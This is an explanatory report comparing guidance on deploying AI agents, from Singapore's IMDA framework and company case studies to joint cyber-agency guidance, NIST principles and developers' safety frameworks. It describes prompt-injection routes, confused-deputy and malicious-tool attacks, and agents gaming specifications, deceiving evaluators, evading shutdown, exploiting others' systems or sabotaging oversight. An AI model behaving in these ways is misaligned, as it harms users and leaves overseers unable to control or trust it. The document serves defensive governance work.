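None of the factors covers the underlying model's skill, which mattered in the gym waitlist case. IMDA says its list isn't exhaustive, so a careful organisation can add it.

### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

The clearest example of this kind of assessment comes from Dayos, a company based in Singapore that sells software for automating office work. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and, by its account, saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the launch, it scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Could someone undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? The answers put each type of ticket in one of three tiers, as IMDA describes:

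| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts without an engineer once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it |
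| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Takes no part |

For example, if an employee can't log in, the agent proposes a password reset, the employee confirms and the ticket closes. If a connection between two systems fails, the agent reads the logs, finds the probable cause and writes a summary, but changes nothing until an engineer approves.

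None of the three questions is about likelihood, so Dayos's method handles rare disasters better than the ARC Framework does. One such disaster is the improbable payment fraud that can fall below GovTech's threshold. Under Dayos's method, a payment of several million dollars would belong in Tier 3 because it is so hard to recover, and the agent couldn't make it at all. However, people must also handle every Tier 3 ticket that the agent would have got right.

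Tier 1 is the weak point, because mistakes with password resets and access requests can do lasting damage. Dayos argues otherwise, on the grounds that every Tier 1 action is reversible. A company can withdraw access from someone who shouldn't have had it, but it can't take back the files that person has already copied. If an impostor persuades the agent to reset a colleague's password, asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor is the one confirming. The boundary with Tier 3 is also unclear, since granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. A safer rule would count an action as reversible only if its consequences can also be undone.

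### Limits, identity and permissions

Once an organisation has chosen a task for an agent, IMDA advises limiting the agent's tools, its autonomy and the damage it can do if it fails. For example, a coding assistant with up-to-date software documentation may not need to search the web. An agent that runs code should do so in an isolated environment, and staff should be able to take the agent offline.

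IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions. The travel assistant's owner could write "never spend more than 600 dollars" in its instructions, but the model might misread or forget that line, or a hidden command might override it. A payment tool that rejects any charge over 600 dollars would still enforce the limit in those cases.

Limits also depend on knowing which agent is acting and for whom. Most login and permission systems assume a single person with fixed rights, so they work badly for an agent that serves several people with different rights or creates further agents to help it. IMDA says the industry hasn't solved these problems, and it recommends interim practices. Organisations should give each agent its own identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Logs should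 record whether the agent was acting independently or on someone's behalf. A central system should issue all identities, so that staff can find and remove those they no longer need.

Under the framework, an agent's permissions should cover only what its task requires, expire after a set time or session, and not pass to another agent. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, a junior employee who can't open the salary file could ask an agent for its contents.

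Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies such limits to an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expense claims are allowable and how much it may transfer in total. The agent receives reference codes instead of names, salaries and account numbers, which stay in a secure part of the hardware. That hardware also checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. An attacker who hijacked the agent would find no salaries in its memory. A wrong payment within the permitted total might still go through, so someone must check the amounts.

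### Tracing untrusted data

For guidance on attacks, IMDA refers organisations to the Cyber Security Agency's addendum on securing agentic AI. It recommends threat modelling, or working out in detail how an attacker might compromise a particular system. For instance, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's memory for the agent to use later.

One technique for this is taint tracing. Assessors map every workflow and interaction in the system, then follow how untrusted data could move through it. In the travel assistant, they would mark the hotel's web page as untrusted. Once the model reads the page, they must treat everything the model produces as potentially influenced by an outsider. The model can also open the folder with the passport scan and use the email tool, so the map shows a route from a stranger's web page, through a private file, to an outgoing email.

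Taint tracing can therefore find the dangerous combinations of capabilities that the ARC Framework's register leaves out, and show where to intervene. For example, if the owner gives web browsing to a separate agent, that agent should pass on only prices and dates in a fixed format. But someone has to draw an accurate map, and a swarm of agents that hand work to one another may have too many routes to draw.

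The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) consulted the public on a draft of the addendum in 2025 and announced the final text on 17 June 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The addendum's measures are voluntary and supplement the agency's general guidelines on securing AI systems. On the web page for CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the release is still marked "for public consultation", probably a leftover from the draft. IMDA last updated the Model Framework 12 days before the announcement, so its links still lead to the draft, and organisations will need to look up the final version themselves.

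### Who is responsible for what

Several companies may help build and run one agent. A model developer trains the language model, a platform provider supplies the software for building and running agents, and a system provider builds the finished product. Others supply tools. The deployer puts the agent to use, and end users work with it or talk to it. One company may fill several of these roles.

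IMDA's main principle is that the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what it does. It doesn't list duties for each party. A hotel chain that buys a booking agent is accountable for double bookings, even if another company built the agent and a third trained the model. Legal liability for the agent itself is a separate question. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* quotes the minister as saying that it was "too early" to decide whether the law should assign it.

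The deployer should therefore use contracts to settle who provides what, particularly on security, performance and data protection. It should also ask suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data, and look for features such as logs of every tool the agent has used. This is sound advice for a bank, but a small shop lacks the bargaining power to follow it fully and will usually have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. If those terms leave too much uncertain, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less to do.

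MSD, which has 75,000 employees, takes the last of these approaches. By default, it allows an agent built into another company's software to act only within that software. The vendor has presumably tested the agent there, but may not have tested it in other systems.

Organisations also need to divide responsibility internally. In IMDA's example, senior leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. PwC Singapore also assigns an owner to each use. For a system that drafts sections of internal reports, the owner confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, while specialists check every draft before anyone relies on it.

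### Automation bias

Human approval works only if the human is paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. This bias makes oversight harder as agents improve, because a reviewer who has approved 500 good proposals is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

IMDA's first remedy is to ask for approval less often, and only for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice the normal length) and anything the user has chosen to control personally. Requests should be short and state the risk clearly. For the most serious actions, the organisation can make reviewers write down their reasons before they decide. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

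The organisation should also check the reviewers. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. Few rejections or very quick approvals may mean that reviewers are approving everything automatically.

These numbers are useful but ambiguous, because a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is good at its job, and a fast reviewer may be an expert. An organisation could tell the difference by adding a few deliberately bad proposals to the queue, without letting them take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. IMDA doesn't suggest this, but airport security staff face similar tests with images of fake weapons.

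Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. People who use agents to write software because they can't program may be unable to judge the code. Reading the agent's stated reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. IMDA warns that the reasoning may not reflect what led to the action.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. This spares users repeated prompts, but one careless approval can last indefinitely. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again when a previously approved type of command looks suspicious. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the agent describes its own command, so a user who can't read code has to rely on that description to know what the command will do.

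### Technical controls and gradual release

For technical safeguards, IMDA again favours fixed rules over instructions, especially for high-risk actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, which another model may be better at recognising. Other controls work while the agent is running, such as a rate limit that stops it from using a tool too many times.

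Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, uses fixed rules to control agents that fill in security questionnaires. This task used to take one financial institution more than 100 hours and now takes 15 minutes. Early on, the agents relied on expired documents. The team organised the documents by version and expiry date, rather than telling the agents to be more careful, so that the system would retrieve only current ones. Separate checks assess each answer, and the system stops if an answer still fails after three attempts.

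IMDA also advises organisations to test agents before release. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a starter kit that builds on this testing guidance. Since tests can't cover everything, IMDA recommends then releasing agents gradually. GovTech, for example, began with two coding assistants in October 2025. It limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems and blocked connections to outside tools. It worked on central logging and a list of approved connections before it began extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

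After release, the organisation should log what its agents do and decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor anomaly can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should stop the agent until someone has looked into the problem. The organisation should also review changes, because a small modification to one agent can affect others. Rewording an instruction may need only a light review, but replacing the model may need a full one.

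### What users should know

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an organisation's agents, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their own work. It says organisations should tell customers at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent. Organisations should also tell them what the agent is authorised to do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if something goes wrong. Workday, which uses agents in its own recruitment, also tells users what the agents can't do, such as make hiring decisions.

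Employees also need training, including in the common ways that agents fail, and they need to keep practising the work they hand over to agents. Agents often take on the simple tasks through which new staff learn a job, so if the agents later break down, there may be nobody left who can do the work without them.

IMDA suggests telling users to double-check everything an agent produces, which is too much to expect of them. Most won't do it, because of the automation bias that IMDA itself describes. Such a notice may be worth having, but an organisation shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

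### OpenClaw

In May 2026 IMDA published a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. It was a demanding test of the framework's advice because OpenClaw launched with few security controls and permissive default settings. In its summary, IMDA advises organisations to keep OpenClaw away from critical systems, sensitive data and financial transactions, and to avoid installing it on anyone's main computer. It also advises using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything.

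The system itself should enforce human approval, because the agent may forget or bypass an instruction to ask for it. Staff should try to make the agent break any restriction before relying on it. They should also log every action the agent takes and avoid leaving it unsupervised for long periods. These recommendations are more concrete than most of the framework and may be the best place for a small organisation to start.

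### Organisations that can't monitor their agents

One could reasonably object that many organisations can't do the monitoring the framework calls for. Someone must read the logs, investigate the alerts, audit the reviewers and be ready to stop an agent at any hour. A bank can hire people to do this, but a dental practice that uses an agent to answer patients' emails probably can't. IMDA admits that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and that it is difficult to find the important events in huge volumes of logs.

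Such an organisation can narrow what the agent may do. IMDA recommends more monitoring where limits are unreliable, which implies that an agent with firm limits needs less. The dental practice could let its agent draft replies but not send them, and offer appointment times without opening patients' records. A mistake would then usually be a bad draft, which the receptionist would see before any patient did. The practice would lose some convenience, but that is reasonable if it can't supervise an agent that does more.

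Narrowing an agent's permissions works only if someone knows which permissions are dangerous and the product lets the customer change them. It also works better against some harms than others. An agent that can't write to a database can't corrupt it, but an agent that can read private files and contact outsiders can leak those files, however few other tools it has. Safe default settings from vendors would therefore help small organisations more than advice on monitoring. The Model Framework addresses deployers, so it can only encourage them to ask vendors for such settings.

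## What do other governments ask of organisations that deploy agents?

Outside Singapore, the most complete government advice on deploying agents comes from cyber security agencies. They are stricter than IMDA about where an organisation should use an agent, but they offer no method for scoring the risk. Standards bodies and data protection authorities have also begun to publish on agents, though much of their work so far consists of questions and principles.

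### Careful adoption of agentic AI

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the Canadian edition of guidance that the Centre wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies published the guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). Canada's web edition dates from 21 July.

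The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is voluntary guidance for government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses. It has separate parts on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. An organisation that buys its agents can use the parts on design and development as a checklist when it compares products.

The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security programmes, because agents are software and face many of the same attacks as other software. An appendix lists what organisations should have in place before they deploy any agent, such as a tested plan for responding to incidents, and passwords and keys that expire when a job is finished.

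### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and illustrate each with an invented case.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. In one example, a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. It gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, because someone with few rights gets a trusted party with many rights to act for them. The audit log shows only the agent's genuine identity, so the actions look legitimate.

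Design and configuration risks come from how a system is put together. Suppose a customer support agent includes another company's scheduling component, and the system checks permissions only at startup. If an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still use the old approval to reach sensitive account functions. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

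Behaviour risks include specification gaming, in which an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also class deception as a behaviour risk, warning that an agent may act differently during an evaluation, misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or hide a vulnerability instead of reporting it. An organisation that uses the current ARC register would need to add an entry for deception.

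Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One agent's invented answer can become the next agent's input. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an attacker can write one for a malicious tool. The attacker can also give the tool nearly the same name as a legitimate one.

Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents helped approve a mistaken payment, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused the error. They may also be unable to reproduce it, because an agent can act differently when given the same request again.

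The boundaries between the classes are loose. In the agencies' example of a behaviour risk, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. The agent followed its instructions, so the fault is really in its permissions. Removing its access to the logs would be a more reliable remedy than training the model to refuse such requests.

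### Privilege and identity

Much of the agencies' advice on privilege resembles IMDA's, such as giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time. The agencies go further by asking that systems verify an agent's identity and authority at every request, which would have stopped the attack on the customer support agent. They also say agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, or pass them on without a time limit and a record of who granted what.

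Like IMDA, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity, and they add detail on keeping a registry of all agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. This is a practical answer to agent sprawl, because a forgotten agent would either turn up in the comparison or fail to connect to anything.

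The agencies also suggest dividing the work among agents with separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", and strictly controlling what one agent passes to another. For the travel assistant, this would mean leaving web browsing to a Reader that has no payment or email tool.

The agencies want agents to prove their identity by showing that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This check would expose an impostor or a tampered copy, but it wouldn't detect prompt injection, which leaves an agent's code unchanged. A hijacked travel assistant would pass the check and then email the passport scan under its own valid identity. Only limits on what it may send, and to whom, would stop it.

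### Monitoring and human approval

The agencies recommend monitoring everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning and final output. Software should compare this activity with the agent's normal pattern and raise an alert or pause the agent if it is unusual. It should also flag when the agent's stated intentions don't match its actions. Agents should not be able to write to their own logs, and any request to delete a log should wait for a human's approval.

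Like IMDA, the agencies admit that this is hard, and add that tools may act outside the monitored area. They recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and storing logs efficiently without losing critical information.

The agencies' most important rule on human approval is that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need it. Approval should come before any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. To find these actions, an organisation should classify everything the agent does by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies provide no scale, threshold or rule for combining the three. An organisation could borrow GovTech's 1-to-5 scales for impact and likelihood, and Dayos's question about undoing a mistake for reversibility.

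For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. This would reduce reviewers' workload, but it requires agents different enough to make different mistakes. Three agents built on the same model may all follow the same hidden command. The agencies also describe agents relying on one another's false outputs as a structural risk, but they don't explain how a vote among agents would avoid it.

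They also have little to say about whether human approvers are paying attention, and they suggest nothing like IMDA's checks on reviewers.

### Hidden skills and unexpected interactions

The guidance improves on both Singaporean frameworks most clearly in its attention to the model's skill. The agencies recommend capability elicitation, which is testing meant to bring out abilities that an agent doesn't show in ordinary use. For example, testers can take the best of several attempts at a task, or give the agent more computing time and different tools. They should also check regularly whether the agent can get past its guardrails, its monitors and the requirement for human approval.

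Such tests might have warned the gym-booking agent's owner that the agent could find and exploit a weakness in someone else's system. But most deployers lack the expertise to run them, and the agencies direct their advice on elicitation mainly at developers and vendors. A deployer could at least ask its vendor for the results.

The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for failures that arise between components. It examines how people, software and equipment control one another, so it can reveal a dangerous interaction even when every part works as designed. It is also another way to find the combinations of capabilities that GovTech's register leaves out. A companion method, Causal Analysis using System Theory, analyses past incidents in the same way.

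### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' strongest recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Suitable tasks are repetitive and well defined. Before automating a task, an organisation should consider whether it needs the task at all, since removing an unnecessary approval step may be safer than giving it to an agent.

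Singapore's approach is more permissive. The payroll agent in IMDA's case study works with salaries and bank details. Because this data is sensitive, the agent would fail the joint guidance's test no matter how well its owner had secured it.

The agencies are cautious because they consider current methods of evaluating agents so sensitive to small changes in wording, and so unlike real conditions, that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. If nobody can show that an agent is secure, it makes sense to use it only where a failure would do little harm.

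They don't define a low-risk task, however. Even an assistant that sorts email may have access to medical letters and contracts in the inbox. Read strictly, the rule would exclude most agents that deal with customers, because they need customers' data, but it would exclude very little if read loosely. A company that has already bought an agent has a strong incentive to choose the loose reading.

The guidance is also inconsistent about whether agents should be limited to low-risk tasks. It opens by saying that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure. Later parts recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. The conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which suggests that they may move on to others. The most sensible reading is that organisations should start with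 low-risk work and need strong evidence before going further, but the agencies don't specify what evidence would be enough.

### NIST's work on agents

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, does much of the work on agents. Its guidance is voluntary, and the parts that would help deployers most are unfinished.

The first step came in January 2026, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes three sources of danger: hostile material that an agent reads, models that someone has corrupted, and models that take harmful actions without any attacker involved. Answers were due by 9 March and will inform voluntary guidelines. CAISI also asked how to measure an agent's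 security but did not propose a method.

A second project deals with identity. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper is about how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter their systems and act with limited supervision. In an August post that drew on the public comments, NIST said that many of the weaknesses in current deployments have troubled identity systems for decades.

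On 27 October the project produced ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, an agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

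If the travel assistant logs in to an airline's website with its owner's password, the airline can't tell which of them bought the ticket, and the owner can't withdraw the assistant's access without changing her password. Under NIST's principles, the assistant would have separate credentials that expire after the trip.

Another principle separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. A fixed rule should determine whether a payment is allowed, and it should give the same answer every time, however persuasive the text that influenced the model. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". IMDA also prefers limits that don't depend on the model following instructions.

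NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide. It asks organisations to apply the principles according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its surroundings, and the data and tools it can reach. These are much the same as IMDA's factors. But the principles cover only part of the problem. Better credentials would have made the gym-booking agent easier to trace, but wouldn't have fixed the vulnerability it exploited.

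In October, NIST also joined NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding when agents act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. They include confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices are for developers of the most advanced models to use during training and evaluation. They aren't intended for a company whose customer service agent issues improper refunds, although watching for unexpected activity and shutting it down would be good advice there too.

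Deployers may get more from NIST's planned update to its general guide on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cyber security incidents and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would be valuable because an agent can delete a customer database without any attacker, and a company's security team may not treat that as an incident. NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

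Some names in these documents are new because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the identity project's title has changed to match.

### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities focus on the personal data that agents use. On 20 July 2026, France's authority, the CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council published a note on agentic AI. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* describes it as exploratory. The two bodies consider where autonomous systems may strain the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and identify legal and technical measures that could reduce the risks. They don't set out definitive expectations or promise further guidance.

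An organisation therefore can't comply with or breach the note, but the GDPR still applies to its agents. That law requires organisations to know in advance why they are using someone's data. This is harder with an agent than with a fixed program, because an agent chooses its own steps and may open a file that nobody expected it to need.

Inside Global Tech also lists Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and Spain's data protection authority among the regulators that have commented on agentic AI. The CNIL links its work to discussions among G7 data protection authorities, so these authorities may move closer to a common position. The United Kingdom's security advice is the joint guidance that its National Cyber Security Centre helped to write.

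### Governments' own agents

People usually have only one public office where they can apply for a benefit or a licence, so they can't go elsewhere if they dislike its agent, as most companies' customers can. A mistake by the agent can also deprive them of something the law entitles them to.

Officials from several countries have formed a group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, September 2026) introduced the group. The officials believe that agents could improve public services, but that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe. The article represents only its authors' opinions, so it binds no government.

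The group uses an OECD definition under which agentic AI systems generally consist of several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. The cyber security agencies also include systems with a single agent. If a government based rules on the OECD's wording, those rules might not cover a single agent that rejects licence applications on its own, even though it can harm an applicant as much as several agents can.

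For now, the joint guidance is the most concrete advice for public bodies in the five countries that produced it. Taken literally, it would keep agents away from most decisions about benefits, policing and justice, since these are not low-risk and involve sensitive data. It would still allow an agent to sort published documents or draft routine notices. Singapore's ARC Framework for the public sector is more flexible and allows riskier uses if the agency adopts the right controls.

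### Is Singapore's framework the only one?

In a July 2026 review, Raji and Bashir write that Singapore's Model Framework appears to be the only formal framework that explicitly addresses agentic AI, and that neither the European Union nor the United States has introduced one.

This is wrong about government guidance in general. The joint guidance, which is entirely about agents, had been out for about two months, and two of its six authors are American agencies. Even within Singapore, GovTech had published the ARC Framework in 2025.

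The review's method helps explain the mistake. Raji and Bashir searched academic databases for work published from 2020 to 2025, and excluded 33 papers and reports that hadn't been peer reviewed. That is a reasonable way to survey scholarship, but governments don't normally submit their guidance for peer review. The review would have excluded Singapore's own framework, which was published in January 2026 and wasn't peer reviewed.

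A narrower version of the claim is better supported, because no other document in the table is as broad as Singapore's Model Framework. The framework covers accountability, human oversight, technical controls and the people who use or encounter an agent. The joint guidance deals mainly with security, and has no advice on telling customers that they are dealing with an agent or on staff losing skills they no longer practise. NIST's principles are narrower still, and the French note is exploratory. The table isn't a complete list of the world's guidance, though, and a comparable framework from Japan, South Korea, China or elsewhere would refute even the narrower claim.

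| Document | Date | Intended users | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's request for information on agent security | January 2026 | Developers, deployers and researchers | Threats to agents and ways to measure security | Questions to inform voluntary guidelines |
| Joint guidance from six cyber security agencies | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Security of the whole agentic system | Voluntary advice; names impact, likelihood and reversibility but has no scoring scale |
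| CNIL note, with France's AI and Digital Council | 20 July 2026 | Organisations whose agents use personal data | Strains on data protection law | Exploratory discussion |
| OECD working group's article | 25 September 2026 | Governments that use agents | Safe use of agents in public services | Authors' opinions |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Agents that undermine controls in training or evaluation | Ten voluntary practices |
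| NIST's identity principles | 27 October 2026 | Businesses, public agencies and standards bodies | Identity, permissions and records of agents | Ten principles, with a practice guide to follow |

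## How do developers' safety frameworks assess a model?

A developer's safety framework applies while the company is still training the model, earlier than government guidance on agents does. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026).

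The three companies go through roughly the same steps. They choose the harms they consider severe enough to plan for and work out how a model could cause each one. They set capability thresholds, test their models against them, and strengthen the safeguards on any model that reaches one. Then they decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. The tests and the final decision are the hardest parts, because a threshold is a sentence or two of ordinary language and someone has to judge whether a model has reached it.

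### Choosing harms and setting thresholds

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. An agent that wipes one company's customer database would not qualify, because the harm would not be severe enough, even if the loss were irreversible. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the development of further models).

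The "measurable" criterion is odd, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody can measure it. OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for dangers that don't yet meet all the criteria. It includes long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, which matter a great deal for agents, but OpenAI sets no threshold for either.

Google DeepMind also covers manipulation. Version 3.0 of its framework added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" where the stakes are high (iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an equivalent threshold.

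None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, while OpenAI applies both its High and Critical levels to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording of the Critical level and explains why the company placed a model at that level for the first time. Both levels refer to zero-day exploits, attacks that use a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Developer | Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
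|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattack, High | Build zero-day exploits that work remotely on well-protected systems, or give real help with "complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations" |
| OpenAI | Cyberattack, Critical | Build zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal |
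| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
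| Anthropic | Automated research | "Fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI |

Anthropic's footnotes narrow the threshold for novel weapons. The weapons must be able to cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The user must be a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must replace expertise that only a small number of people have, perhaps hundreds worldwide.

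Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is a large difference, because the same hacking skill can trigger stronger safeguards at the other company and none at Anthropic. Anthropic can still discuss cyberattacks in its regular risk reports, since the four thresholds are only the minimum those reports must cover. But its table doesn't tie any particular safeguard to a model's ability to break into computers, the danger that has caused the most trouble with agents in 2026.

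### Where autonomy comes in

An agent's ability to work alone for a long time doesn't trigger safeguards at either company. Anthropic once planned that it would, and its 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without help. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompted further evaluation, because it concluded that the capability levels it first had in mind didn't need stronger safeguards.

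Developers' frameworks now treat autonomy mainly as part of other dangers. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to be able to attack hardened systems without human help, and a model that fully automates research must be able to work without a researcher directing it.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, comes closest to the way a deployer thinks. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deceit. Anthropic lists the threshold in a column labeled "Capability or usage threshold", and two of the conditions, reliance and access, depend on how people use the model. A company could therefore push a model over the threshold by giving it more permissions, without any further training.

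Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. A framework that took effect only at public release would miss it, so Anthropic's risk reports also cover some models that only its staff use, including any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The model may have been in use for weeks by the time the analysis appears.

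The company also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. OpenAI does similar monitoring internally, and Google DeepMind expanded its oversight of internal use in version 3.0 of its framework.

### Testing, safeguards and the decision

Developers need evidence to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold, and Anthropic now specifies less of it in advance. Its first policy named particular evaluations. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic instead had to make a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms. The current version does not list specific tests that will settle the question. This is realistic because tests quickly go out of date, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic admits that companies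 may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately judge such arguments.

Weak testing can also make a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities. It judged the risk that it had underestimated its models to be low.

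The safeguards have to prevent harm both from ordinary use of the product and from theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters. To guard against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users such as legitimate researchers. They also include payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways past the filters) and measures against theft.

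Developers differ on which attackers must be kept from stealing a model. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat depended more on large numbers of people getting unfiltered access, which a jailbreak was more likely to provide. By contrast, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or private groups to a security standard devised by the research organisation RAND, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review.

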